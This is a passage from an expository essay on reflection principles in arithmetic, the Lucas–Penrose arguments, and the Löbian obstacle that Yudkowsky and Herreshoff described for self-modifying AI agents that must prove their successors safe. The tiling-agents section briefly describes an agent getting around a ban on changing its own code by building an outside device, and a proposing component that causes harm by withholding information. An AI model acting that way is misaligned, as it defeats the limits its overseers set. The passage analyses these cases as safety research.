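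The restriction answers Dean's examples, but the commitment now comes from accepting PA together with understanding what proofs are. Isaacson argued that PA alone does not provide that understanding.

Dean also notes that uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀, and asks why anyone who accepts PA should have to accept such strong induction. Horsten answers that statements can be provably equivalent without being equally evident. A person might have good reasons to accept reflection and only later discover that it yields induction up to ε₀.

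### A core commitment with no new arithmetic

Nicolai and Piazza try to keep both the thesis and Dean's examples by dividing the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts T takes on the fixed part, which they call the semantic core. It consists of axioms for a truth predicate and the statement that all of T's axioms are true. The variable part depends on the person's reasons for accepting T.

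The semantic core states that T's axioms are true and that truth behaves normally with "and", "not" and "every", but it adds no theorems in T's own language. The usual argument for soundness is unavailable because it uses induction on the length of proofs, and the core does not allow induction for formulas that contain the truth predicate. A finitist or a follower of Isaacson can therefore accept the core and go no further. A follower of Feferman, who regards induction as valid for any meaningful predicate, extends it to the truth predicate and obtains reflection.

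This explains why people with equal confidence in PA could disagree about reflection. But the fixed part does not imply Con(T), so it does not help a reasoner that wants to add Con(T). Whether the reasoner is entitled to add it depends on whether its grounds for accepting induction also cover formulas that contain the truth predicate.

### From each instance to all of them

Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, aim to derive uniform reflection from simpler principles. As Horsten presents their theory, they write I(T) for everything to which a person who accepts T is implicitly committed, and assume two things about it:

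- **Invariance.** If one can easily recognise that every proof in T′ can be turned into a proof in T, then accepting T involves all the commitments of T′.
- **Reflection.** If one can easily recognise that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then accepting T involves a commitment to "for every x, φ(x)".

"Easily recognise" here means "prove in elementary arithmetic". Neither principle alone gives the person any substantial new commitments. Together they give uniform reflection.

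For a formula φ(x), let θ(p, n) be the sentence "if p codes a proof in T of φ(n), then φ(n)". As before, T proves θ(p, n) for each particular p and n, and elementary arithmetic can prove that it does. Let T′ be elementary arithmetic with all the sentences θ(p, n) as extra axioms. Every proof in T′ can be turned into a proof in T, so by Invariance, accepting T involves all the commitments of T′. Every θ(p, n) is an axiom of T′, so by Reflection, those commitments include "for every p and n, θ(p, n)", which is uniform reflection for φ.

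*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) obtains the result with an even weaker theory in place of elementary arithmetic, and treats a person as committed to at least uniform reflection.

Horsten finds the derivation correct but thinks it leaves the original problem unsolved. The principle Reflection is itself a small uniform reflection rule. If T already supported this step, the derivation would show that T proves uniform reflection for itself, which is impossible for a consistent T. Someone who doubts that accepting T commits her to uniform reflection can reasonably doubt Reflection too.

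Cezary Cieśliński's theory of believability takes a similar step in a different way, by adding a predicate for "believable" to the language. All of T's theorems are believable, and so is anything that follows from believable sentences by modus ponens. After proving that φ(x) is believable for every x, one may also infer that "for every x, φ(x)" is believable.

For any number n, the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in PA" is believable, because PA proves it whether it is true or false. If it is true, PA can verify it. If it is false, PA is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including this one. By the generalising rule, Con(PA) is therefore believable too. The theory proves only that Con(PA) is believable, not Con(PA) itself. The idea is that someone who has shown a sentence to be believable, and has no reason against it, should accept it.

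*Reflecting on believability* compares this theory with the main alternatives and finds that the formal results favour it. But it also argues that the theory fails to show that the notion of truth adds little to what we know, which was one of its purposes. When used to justify Con(PA), the theory also depends on the generalising rule, which goes from every instance to the general statement, a step PA cannot take for its own theorems.

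### Entitlement without a proof

Alternatively, the reasoner may need no argument. Horsten and Leigh (2017), in *Truth is Simple*, held that people are often entitled to rely on reflection principles they have no justification for. Horsten defended this view in *On Reflection* and developed it in his later book, using Crispin Wright's notion of entitlement. According to Wright, one may trust some presuppositions of an inquiry without evidence, provided there is no reason to doubt them and any attempt to justify them would rely on something no more secure.

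Horsten imagines a mathematician who believes exactly what PA proves and has never thought about its consistency. She comes to believe in it in three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. She asks what would happen if she derived a contradiction in PA, and realises that she would have to give up some of its axioms. She has therefore been relying on its consistency all along.
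3. She learns how to code proofs as numbers, and sees that Con(PA) expresses what she has been relying on.

At the second stage she can either come to believe that PA is consistent or reduce her confidence in PA. She cannot rationally believe all the axioms fully and still regard a contradiction as a real possibility. Horsten knows mathematicians who take the second option with the set theory ZFC, continuing to use it but with some reservations. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Luca Castaldo and Maciej Głowacki examine what such merely instrumental acceptance commits a person to.

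The entitlement also depends on the reasoner having good reasons for the original axioms. Horsten's example is a man who believes whatever a guru teaches because he assumes the guru is holy. When the man notices that he relies on the guru, he may come to believe that the guru is reliable, but he is not entitled to this belief.

Volker Halbach says he would not accept this reasoning in a logic exam in place of a proof of soundness. His objection has some force, since logicians have made serious mistakes even in stating systems of rules. But Horsten is describing when a belief is reasonable, not offering a proof, and he extends the account only to consistency and perhaps local reflection. Brauer adds that entitlement is usually considered weaker than justification, so even if Horsten is right, the mathematician has less support for Con(PA) than for PA's axioms. If each further stage of a progression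 depended on such an entitlement, there would be little reason to think her confidence should stay the same throughout.

### Reasonable theories that reflection makes inconsistent

Adding reflection to a sound arithmetical theory always gives another sound theory, so iterating it from PA is safe. In March 2026, Halbach constructed examples to show that this does not hold for some theories that look reasonable.

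One theory adds to PA a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the predicate itself. Its axioms make truth behave as expected with "not", "and" and "every". The theory can prove that the rules of logic preserve truth, and it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not. We can extend the theory by adding the statement that everything it proves is true, then do the same to each new theory. After any finite number of steps, all the arithmetical theorems are still true. But the theory that combines all the finite stages is ω-inconsistent, like PA + ¬Con(PA), and one more application of reflection makes it inconsistent.

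Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. If accepting a theory involves accepting everything that repeated reflection yields, then anyone who accepts this apparently harmless theory is committed to every sentence. A defender of the thesis can answer that the theory was never reasonable, but must then explain what is wrong with it other than its behaviour under reflection. Halbach says that more examples are needed to assess the objection.

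He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On his account, people who accept PA quickly also adopt a theory of truth for it, or assume that its axioms describe some structure. They then piece together an informal proof of soundness and forget the extra assumptions it used. This seems a plausible explanation of why Con(PA) strikes people as obvious. It gives no reason to doubt Con(PA), since most mathematicians would accept the extra assumptions if asked, but it suggests that a reasoner with an unfamiliar theory should look for such assumptions before adding reflection.

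Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, also rejects some of the arguments for the thesis. Some philosophers had concluded from the thesis that a consistency proof can never give anyone a reason to believe a theory is consistent, because anyone who accepts the axioms is already committed to their consistency. Heck proposes that a soundness proof explains why the reflection principles are true, whether or not anyone needs persuading of them.

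### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

On a very strong version of the thesis, nobody can be justified in believing a theory with computable axioms without also being justified in believing its reflection principles. If that were true, no such theory could contain exactly the arithmetical sentences that a person is justified in believing, and people would surpass every machine. Horsten regards this as a reason to reject the strong version, because no argument that people surpass every machine has won general acceptance.

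Lucas gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). It can be set out as follows:

1. The arithmetical sentences that a machine can produce as true are the theorems of some theory with computable axioms.
2. A machine that is to be a model of a human mind must be consistent and able to do elementary arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence of its theory.
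4. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
5. No machine is therefore an adequate model of the human mind.

In *Minds and Machines* (1960), Hilary Putnam had already objected to the fourth premise, in reply to a similar suggestion by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A machine with theory T can also prove that if T is consistent, then G_T is true, so a person can go further only by knowing that T is consistent. A theory that contained everything a human mathematician could ever prove would presumably be too complicated for anyone to tell by looking at it whether it was consistent.

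Lucas answered that the burden lies with whoever claims that the machine is a model of his mind. An inconsistent machine produces every sentence, which a mind does not do. If the machine's defender vouches for its consistency, Lucas can accept that assurance and assert the Gödel sentence. David Lewis replied in 1979 that Lucas produces the sentence after being told that the machine is consistent, whereas the machine has not been given that information. Given Con(T) as a premise, the machine can produce G_T as well.

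In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what the argument does establish. Suppose a program lists exactly the sentences I can prove, and I can prove that this program lists only sentences I can prove. I know that whatever I can prove is true, so I can prove that the listed sentences are consistent. The program must then list this consistency statement. So the theory it generates proves its own consistency, which is impossible if the theory is consistent.

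At least one of the two suppositions is therefore false. Lucas rejected the first, but it may equally be that I am such a program and cannot prove which one I am. Brauer similarly concludes that nobody can be mathematically certain that a given computable list of axioms yields all and only the sentences of which they are mathematically certain.

### Whether a person can keep adding Gödel sentences

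One could also program the machine to add its own Gödel sentences. Lucas pointed out that the improved machine would still be a machine, so it would have a Gödel sentence that he could produce. The mathematician I. J. Good replied in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967) that the contest then becomes one of naming ordinals. A machine can add Gödel sentences through all the stages for which it has notations, and Lucas can outdo it only by naming a later stage. No program generates notations for all the computable ordinals, but nothing suggests that people have a general method for this either.

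Douglas Hofstadter developed the point in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). The first limit stages follow a pattern that anyone can describe, but later ones require a pattern for the patterns. Each time a scheme for naming the stages runs out, someone has to invent a new one, and new schemes become harder to find. Any particular person will eventually meet a theory that is still incomplete but too complicated for them to work out its Gödel sentence.

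A result of Feferman and Clifford Spector, which the mathematician François Dorais described on Aaronson's blog in a discussion of Turing's work, makes it even less likely that persistence would be enough. It concerns routes that pass through a notation for every computable ordinal, adding a consistency statement at each stage. Some of these routes prove every true Π1 sentence and others do not. Every route that does is more complicated than Kleene's whole system of notations, which no program can list. So somebody who follows a route simple enough to describe will miss some true Π1 sentences even if they never stop.

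C. H. Whiteley had offered a simpler reply in 1962, using a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so without inconsistency, while Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that other people's minds are of a different kind from his.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose defended two arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the first, he concludes that human mathematicians do not find out mathematical truths using an algorithm they know to be sound. This is close to what Benacerraf had allowed. Mathematicians could still be using an algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish, though Penrose gave separate reasons for thinking this unlikely.

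His second argument tries to avoid Putnam's objection by obtaining the machine's soundness from the person's own. In the philosopher David Chalmers's reconstruction, it has these steps:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that theory F captures everything I can establish, and that I know this.
2. I know that my own reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". On the supposition this statement is true, so I know that F′ is sound too.
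4. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
6. But on the supposition, what I can establish is exactly what F′ proves, which is a contradiction.
7. I am therefore not F, whichever theory F is.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers located the fault in the second step, the assumption that I know my own reasoning is sound. He showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without assuming "I am F". Like the visitor to Smullyan's island, a reasoner who can form a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence" becomes inconsistent if she believes that she is consistent. The argument doesn't require her beliefs to be computable, so it would also apply to a mind that no program could simulate.

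The other assumptions were already inconsistent, so the contradiction in the sixth step is no evidence against "I am F". We have to give up the claim to know with certainty that our own reasoning is sound. A person's reasoning may be sound, and she may have good evidence that it is, but she cannot include its soundness among the conclusions of that reasoning.

Penrose replied in 1996 that he needed to assume soundness only for Π1 sentences. The logicians Per Lindström and Stewart Shapiro later examined the second argument in detail, and both concluded that it fails.

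### A machine that knows it is a machine

In the same 1951 lecture, Gödel claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are arithmetical problems the mind can never solve. He later acknowledged that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, although they could not prove that it was equivalent.

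William Reinhardt studied this possibility in the 1980s with a formal theory of knowledge. The theory extends PA with an operator K, where Kφ means "the knower knows φ". The knower knows the consequences of what she knows, and if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. Whatever she knows is true, and she knows this as well. Chalmers's contradiction does not arise, because K attaches to sentences and not to their codes. The diagonal lemma therefore does not produce a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this".

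Self-reference returns if the knower finds out which program she is. Use Post's numbered list of programs B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and suppose the knower knows the following about a particular program B_v: for every n, it generates n exactly when she knows that Bₙ does not generate n. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. If B_v generated v, she would know that B_v does not generate v. What she knows is true, so B_v would not generate v.
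2. B_v therefore does not generate v.
3. She can follow this reasoning herself, so she knows that B_v does not generate v.
4. By the description of B_v, it then does generate v.

Reinhardt proved in this way that the knower cannot know of any particular program that it matches her knowledge. But if she knows only that some program matches it, she has no particular program to apply the argument to. Reinhardt conjectured that this weaker knowledge is consistent with the rest of his theory, and Timothy Carlson published a proof in 2000. A knower can therefore know that she is a machine and that everything she knows is true, as long as she does not know which machine she is.

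The third step also uses her knowledge that whatever she knows is true. A reasoner that gives up this knowledge instead can know its own code. Samuel Alexander constructed such a machine in 2014.

| Knows that its knowledge is true | Knows which program it is | Possible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No, only that there is one | Yes (Carlson) |
| No | Yes | Yes (Alexander) |
| Yes | Yes | No (Reinhardt) |

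Carlson's theorem refutes the claim that Gödel's theorem alone rules out people being machines. It does not prove that they are, since human knowledge may not fit Reinhardt's axioms. Unlike Carlson's knower, a program that can read its own source code can find out exactly which program it is. It could then have no general proof that its conclusions are true.

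## An agent that must prove its successor safe

A program that can rewrite its own code has to decide whether to trust the program it would become. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only on proofs, and it can build another agent that does the same. If both agents use the same axioms, Löb's theorem prevents the first from proving that the second is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

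### Why the agent demands proofs

Testing a modified program on sample problems shows how well it does on average but leaves some chance of a serious failure. If an agent modifies itself many times, these chances accumulate. If each modification has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 modifications safely.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky argued that proofs avoid this accumulation. If the axioms are true, all the theorems are true, however many modifications depend on them. He had in mind changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that interprets the agent's goals. He also thought that early self-modifications would happen inside a computer chip, which behaves far more predictably than the outside world.

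*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent can prove theorems of PA without observing anything, but its proofs about an external goal depend on the probabilities it assumes for its observations. Even when the agent relies on past observations, it assumes that its memory works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set this problem aside at first by giving their agent a fully known, deterministic environment.

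### The step that needs the child's axioms to be sound

The parent agent A₁ has a goal G. For an action b, Safe(b) is the sentence "if b happens, then either G comes about or nothing important changes". A₁ performs b only after proving Safe(b) in its theory T.

Suppose the goal is for two registers, memory cells that each hold a number, to contain numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. A₁ can write 2 and 6 into the registers, because T proves that these numbers meet both conditions. It can also build a child, A₀, that follows the same rule as A₁ and finds and writes suitable numbers itself. Building the child is also an action, so A₁ must first prove that building A₀ is safe.

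Suppose A₀ also uses T. As before, □ means "T proves". A₁ would like to carry out this argument in T:

1. If A₀ performs an action b, then □Safe(b). This follows from A₀'s code, which performs an action only after checking a proof that it is safe.
2. For every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. So if A₀ performs b, then Safe(b) holds, and b either brings about G or changes nothing important.
4. If A₀ performs no action, nothing important changes.
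5. Building A₀ is therefore safe.

Line 2 is the claim that the child's axioms are sound, at least for sentences about the safety of actions. This claim is an instance of uniform reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if it proves Safe(b). A₁ could therefore complete the argument only by proving in advance that every action open to the child is safe, including actions the child should reject.

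A₁ can easily calculate that 3 and 5 sum to 8 but multiply to 15. It still cannot prove that A₀ will never find a proof that writing 3 and 5 to the registers is safe. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the sentence that this action is safe. To rule out such a proof, A₁ would have to prove that T is consistent.

A₁ could instead run the child's search itself, see that it ends with 2 and 6, and prove that writing those numbers is safe. But A₁ would then have done the child's work, which it could not do for a much more capable child.

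People who design such a system do not face this difficulty, because they can trust T without proving it sound in T. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a desirable way for an agent to reason, in which it notes that its successor reasons much as it does and continues, "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well". A₁ can verify that the two reason alike, but it cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound.

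### The same obstacle with uncertain outcomes

The obstacle remains even when the agent has no goal that it either achieves or misses. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied an agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggested action's expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the default's.

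Suppose the suggestion is to build a child of the same design, and that the child's default would do at least as well as the parent's. The parent then needs to show that whatever the child does is at least as good as the child's default. The child either takes its default or has a proof that its chosen action is no worse. To conclude from this proof that the action is no worse, the parent must assume that the child's theory is sound.

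If parent and child share a theory, Löb's theorem again makes this assumption far too strong. The theory would have to prove that every action the child could take, after any observation, is at least as good as its default. The default would then be the worst possible policy, and nobody would want the agent to be able to prove that.

### An agent that trusts its later self too much

Giving the agent the missing assumption as an axiom would make its theory inconsistent, by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that such trust can justify, which they call the procrastination paradox.

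An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice a moment later. The agent reasons that if it waits, next time it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. It trusts its later proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and that it can wait. It reaches the same conclusion every time and never presses the button.

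An agent that uses ordinary set theory, ZFC, cannot make this mistake. It has no general proof that its later proofs are true, so it cannot justify waiting in this way and presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the procrastination paradox here, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Chains of weaker successors

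A₁ can complete the original argument if its theory is stronger than the child's. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. A parent that uses T₇ can prove line 2 for a child that uses T₆. That child can approve a successor that uses T₅, and so on. After seven steps, the chain reaches an agent that uses T₀. That agent can still act on proofs in PA, but it cannot use the argument to approve another agent with the same theory.

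The limit remains even if the chain starts at an infinite stage. Let T_ω combine the axioms of all the finite stages. An agent that uses T_ω can prove reflection for any particular Tₙ, but not for T_ω itself, so its child must use some Tₙ. The parent can make n as large as it likes, but the chain will then have at most n further steps. The parent also cannot leave the choice of n to the child, because T_ω proves that each finite stage is consistent but not the single statement that all of them are.

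The same happens further up. A parent at stage ω·2 could build a child at ω + 1000, which could start a chain of a thousand steps down to ω. The next agent would have to be at a finite stage. A larger starting ordinal allows longer chains, but they are all finite because each successor has a smaller ordinal than its parent, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends. Goodstein sequences reach 0 for the same reason.

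The successors also lose mathematical ability. T₁ proves Goodstein's theorem and PA does not. An agent that uses T₁ could therefore prove that a program for running Goodstein sequences always stops, and start the program on that basis, while its successor, which uses PA, could not. This defeats much of the purpose of self-modification, since an agent would normally build a successor to be more capable than itself.

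### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted from a solution

The word "tiling" in the paper's title refers to a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could approve successors much like itself, with the same goal, which could in turn approve their own successors. The chain should be able to continue indefinitely, without the strength of the agents' theories ever falling below a fixed level.

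They also required the parent to reason about a child without working out exactly what it will do. They named this the Vingean principle after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The parent in the model meets this requirement by proving something about every action the child might take. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general in charge of a whole war. Existing program verification might show that the drone follows its rules of engagement, but the general would have to devise strategies nobody had foreseen.

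Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world. Without this requirement, a designer could easily avoid the obstacle by having separate rules for actions on the outside world and changes to the agent's own code. The agent would have to prove that an outside action achieves the goal, but for a code change it would only have to prove that the new code follows these same rules. It would never need to prove that whatever its successor proves is true.

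The boundary between an agent and the outside world is hard to maintain in practice. Attaching a new processor moves part of the outside world into the agent. An agent forbidden to make some change to its code could build an outside device that makes the change. Fallenstein and Soares add that a self-improving system might spread itself over many computers, leaving no single object that corresponds to the original agent.

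Finally, a realistic agent has to deal with probabilities and limited computing time. A proof remains valid when the agent learns more, but new information can turn a good bet into a bad one. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and someone offers it a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, but only $10 once the agent learns that the coin landed tails. A component that proposes actions could therefore do harm by withholding information, whereas in the logical model, withholding a proof can at worst cause the agent to do nothing. Yudkowsky regarded the problem of withheld information as deeper than the Löbian obstacle.

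Limited computing time creates another difficulty, because an agent that cannot compare every possible action needs a rule for when to stop looking. It may ignore much better options if it accepts anything above a fixed threshold, or settle too early if it switches to any action that improves on its current plan. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent meant to save humanity from an asteroid, whose initial plan is to do nothing. The first improvement it finds might be to save a thousand people and then shut down. It would take that action and never look for a way to save everyone else.

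### Four kinds of trust

The obstacle also affects agents that don't build successors. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, distinguished four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each case, a machine M reasons in a theory S and may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. Here □ means "S proves".

The first case, naturalistic trust, concerns another reasoner in M's environment. M builds an assistant that proves theorems in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant works, but the report establishes only □A, and M cannot infer A from □A. M therefore has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

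Reflective trust concerns M's own future proofs. M may have a short proof that a procedure will produce a proof of A, even though the proof of A would be too long for any computer to write out. M then knows that A is provable but cannot act on it.

A small change to the rule handles both cases by letting □A permit any action that A permits. The remaining two cases are harder.

In the case of reflectively coherent trust, M may act only after proving a general statement, "for every n, A(n)". A theory can often prove each instance without proving the general statement, and this is usually unremarkable. Weaver's example is the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s. Even if this is true for every n, there may be no single reason that covers all the cases. It is more puzzling when M has also proved "for every n, □A(n)", so it knows it can prove every instance, but still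 can't prove the general statement. PA is in this position with Goodstein's theorem. Letting M act on a proof that the general statement is provable does not help, because M may have no such proof.

Disjunctive trust arises when M has proved "A or □A" but neither half. M may act if A is true, and the new rule also lets it act if A is provable. But the rule covers only the separate sentences A, □A, □□A and so on, so it does not let M act on the disjunction. For example, S proves "either S is consistent or S proves that it is", because an inconsistent theory proves everything. If S is sound, it proves neither half. A machine that acted on every such disjunction would in effect be assuming its own consistency.

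Weaver shows that ignoring the word "provable" wherever it occurs when deciding what M may do would let M act on falsehoods. For example, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Removing both references to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Why no theory can always generalise from its own proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether a better choice of theory could solve the third case. They wanted a theory S that proves "for every n, A(n)" whenever it proves "for every n, □A(n)". Weaver proved that no consistent extension of PA with computably enumerable axioms has this property. He used an argument from Feferman's 1962 paper on progressions.

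Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S proves A(g) for every g, as in the argument that Con(PA) is believable. If A(g) is true, S proves it by calculation. If A(g) is false, S is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, including A(g). This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves "for every g, □A(g)".

If S had the desired property, it would also prove "for every g, A(g)". That sentence states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in S, so it is Con(S). By the second incompleteness theorem, S would be inconsistent.

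The proof assumes nothing about how M decides to act, so a different rule for acting cannot make the missing theorem provable in S. But Weaver thought it reasonable for M to act on "for every n, □A(n)" even though S cannot prove the general statement, and he looked for a principled rule that would allow this.

He considered building a successor harder than any of the four cases. M can deal with an assistant's report about A by considering that one sentence, but a parent must approve in advance every judgement its child might make. The parent can avoid this problem by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. The parent then decides what to do with each result, as in the first case. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of its code.

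### How far the model is meant to apply

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the Löbian obstacle would stop AI. In his announcement, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the model was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to a method for playing perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That method would not be enough to build a practical chess computer, but someone who could not describe it would be confused about the game. He thought people who could not solve the paper's simple problems must likewise be far from knowing how to build a stable self-modifying AI.

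MIRI's *New report*, the 2015 announcement of a later paper by Fallenstein and Soares, likewise calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends the model as the best then available for reasoning abstractly about a smarter successor. This leaves open whether an agent that never relied on proofs would meet a similar difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein thought the difficulty was more general, since many of the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts to replace proofs with probabilities.

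Researchers still refer to the model. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites it among the main work on how agents can reason about more capable successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the obstacle that a system cannot fully certify its successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. In the 2013 model, however, a parent can fully certify a child with a weaker theory. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport moved from proof-based agents to agents that maximise expected utility, and looked for conditions under which those agents would preserve their own properties over time.

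## Ways for an agent to trust a successor with the same axioms

A parent can approve a child that uses a weaker theory, but the chain of successors eventually ends. To avoid this, parent and child would have to use the same theory, or a series of theories that never falls below some fixed strength. By Löb's theorem, a parent with a consistent theory cannot use it to prove that everything the theory proves is true, so every proposal changes the rule for acting, the list of theories or the goal that the parent certifies.

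### Changing the rule for acting

In the original model, an agent performs b only after proving Safe(b), which says that b either brings about the goal or changes nothing important. Suppose a new rule asks for a proof of OK(b) instead. The diagonal lemma allows the definition of OK to refer to itself:

OK(b) ↔ Safe(b), or b builds a child that performs an action c only after checking a proof in T of OK(c).

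The parent can now approve a child with the same rule just by reading the child's code. But suppose the parent also wants to know what the child will do:

1. If the child performs c, then □OK(c).
2. For every c, □OK(c) → OK(c).
3. So c is safe, or c builds another child of the same kind.

Line 2 is the reflection principle that T cannot prove. The new rule lets the parent build the child without it, and so without having proved that this is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle excludes this kind of double standard. Line 3 shows another problem, which remains even if T is sound. Each agent can satisfy the rule by building the next one, so the goal may never be achieved.

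Another rule accepts a proof of □Safe(b), □□Safe(b) or the same sentence with more boxes in place of a proof of Safe(b). This handles the first two of Weaver's four cases. But if T is sound, it proves any of these sentences only if it also proves Safe(b), so the rule doesn't help when Safe(b) has no proof.

For example, suppose the child receives a number x and checks whether x codes a proof in T that writing 3 and 5 to the registers is safe. If so, it writes them, and otherwise it does nothing. The parent can prove:

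For every x, T proves that the child's response to x is safe.

If x codes such a proof, T proves that the response is safe. If it doesn't, T can verify that the child does nothing. The parent needs a different statement:

T proves that, for every x, the child's response to x is safe.

The argument fails when it moves "for every x" inside. Writing 3 and 5 is not safe, so the child is safe for every x only if no x codes a proof that writing 3 and 5 is safe. If no such proof exists, T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Weaver used the same gap to show that no suitable theory can always generalise from its own proofs.

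### A descending list with no last theory

One might instead use a list of theories with no last member. Let each theory D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be

Dₙ = PA + uniform reflection for Dₙ₊₁.

An agent that uses D₀ could build a child that uses D₁, and so on forever. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, even though it looks circular because it describes each theory in terms of a later one. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents their proof.

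Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "at least one of D₀, D₁, D₂, … is consistent", and reason in PA + A:

1. Some Dₙ is consistent, by A.
2. Dₙ proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Dₙ proves A.
3. Dₙ therefore proves everything that PA + A proves. Since Dₙ is consistent, PA + A is consistent too.

PA + A proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes A. Everything PA proves is true, so no Dₙ is consistent.

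A list of truth predicates can fail in the same way. Tarski's approach lets each predicate apply to sentences that contain only lower-numbered predicates. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers the reverse, in which each predicate applies to sentences with higher-numbered predicates. The resulting theory implies the list D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, because one can use each predicate to prove the next theory sound.

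Line 2 of the argument requires PA to prove, for all n at once, that Dₙ proves the consistency of Dₙ₊₁. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the general result that no program can list consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves this. But they also cite a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that some program lists sound extensions of PA, each of which proves the next one consistent. A descending list is therefore possible if PA cannot prove that every theory on it proves the next one consistent.

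### Making trust conditional

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the list by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Eₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → for every x, (if Eₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)).

If ZFC is consistent, every ψ(n) is true, and PA can prove each one by checking n. So each Eₙ proves uniform reflection for Eₙ₊₁, and a parent using Eₙ can approve a child using Eₙ₊₁. The argument against the first list fails here because PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, since that would prove ZFC consistent.

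To show that the new theories are consistent, we first reason in ZFC. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction.

1. ψ(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Eₘ have no effect, and Eₘ proves the same theorems as PA.
2. ψ(n) is true for every n below m. Eₘ₋₁ is therefore PA plus uniform reflection for PA, Eₘ₋₂ adds reflection for that theory, and so on up to E₀.
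3. ZFC proves that any finite number of these steps from PA gives a consistent theory, so E₀ is consistent.

ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, E₀ is consistent". Suppose E₀ is inconsistent. Then ZFC can verify this by checking the proof of a contradiction, so ZFC proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, E₀ is too. E₀ proves that E₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence, so E₁ is also consistent. The same reasoning applies to each later theory in the list.

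Łełyk and Walsh credit this technique to the logician Albert Visser, and give a version in which the condition concerns the set theory ZF.

### The false theorem

The repair has a serious drawback: every Eₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let C be the sentence "for every n, ψ(n)", which states that ZFC is consistent.

1. Eₙ + C proves ψ(n), so it proves uniform reflection for Eₙ₊₁.
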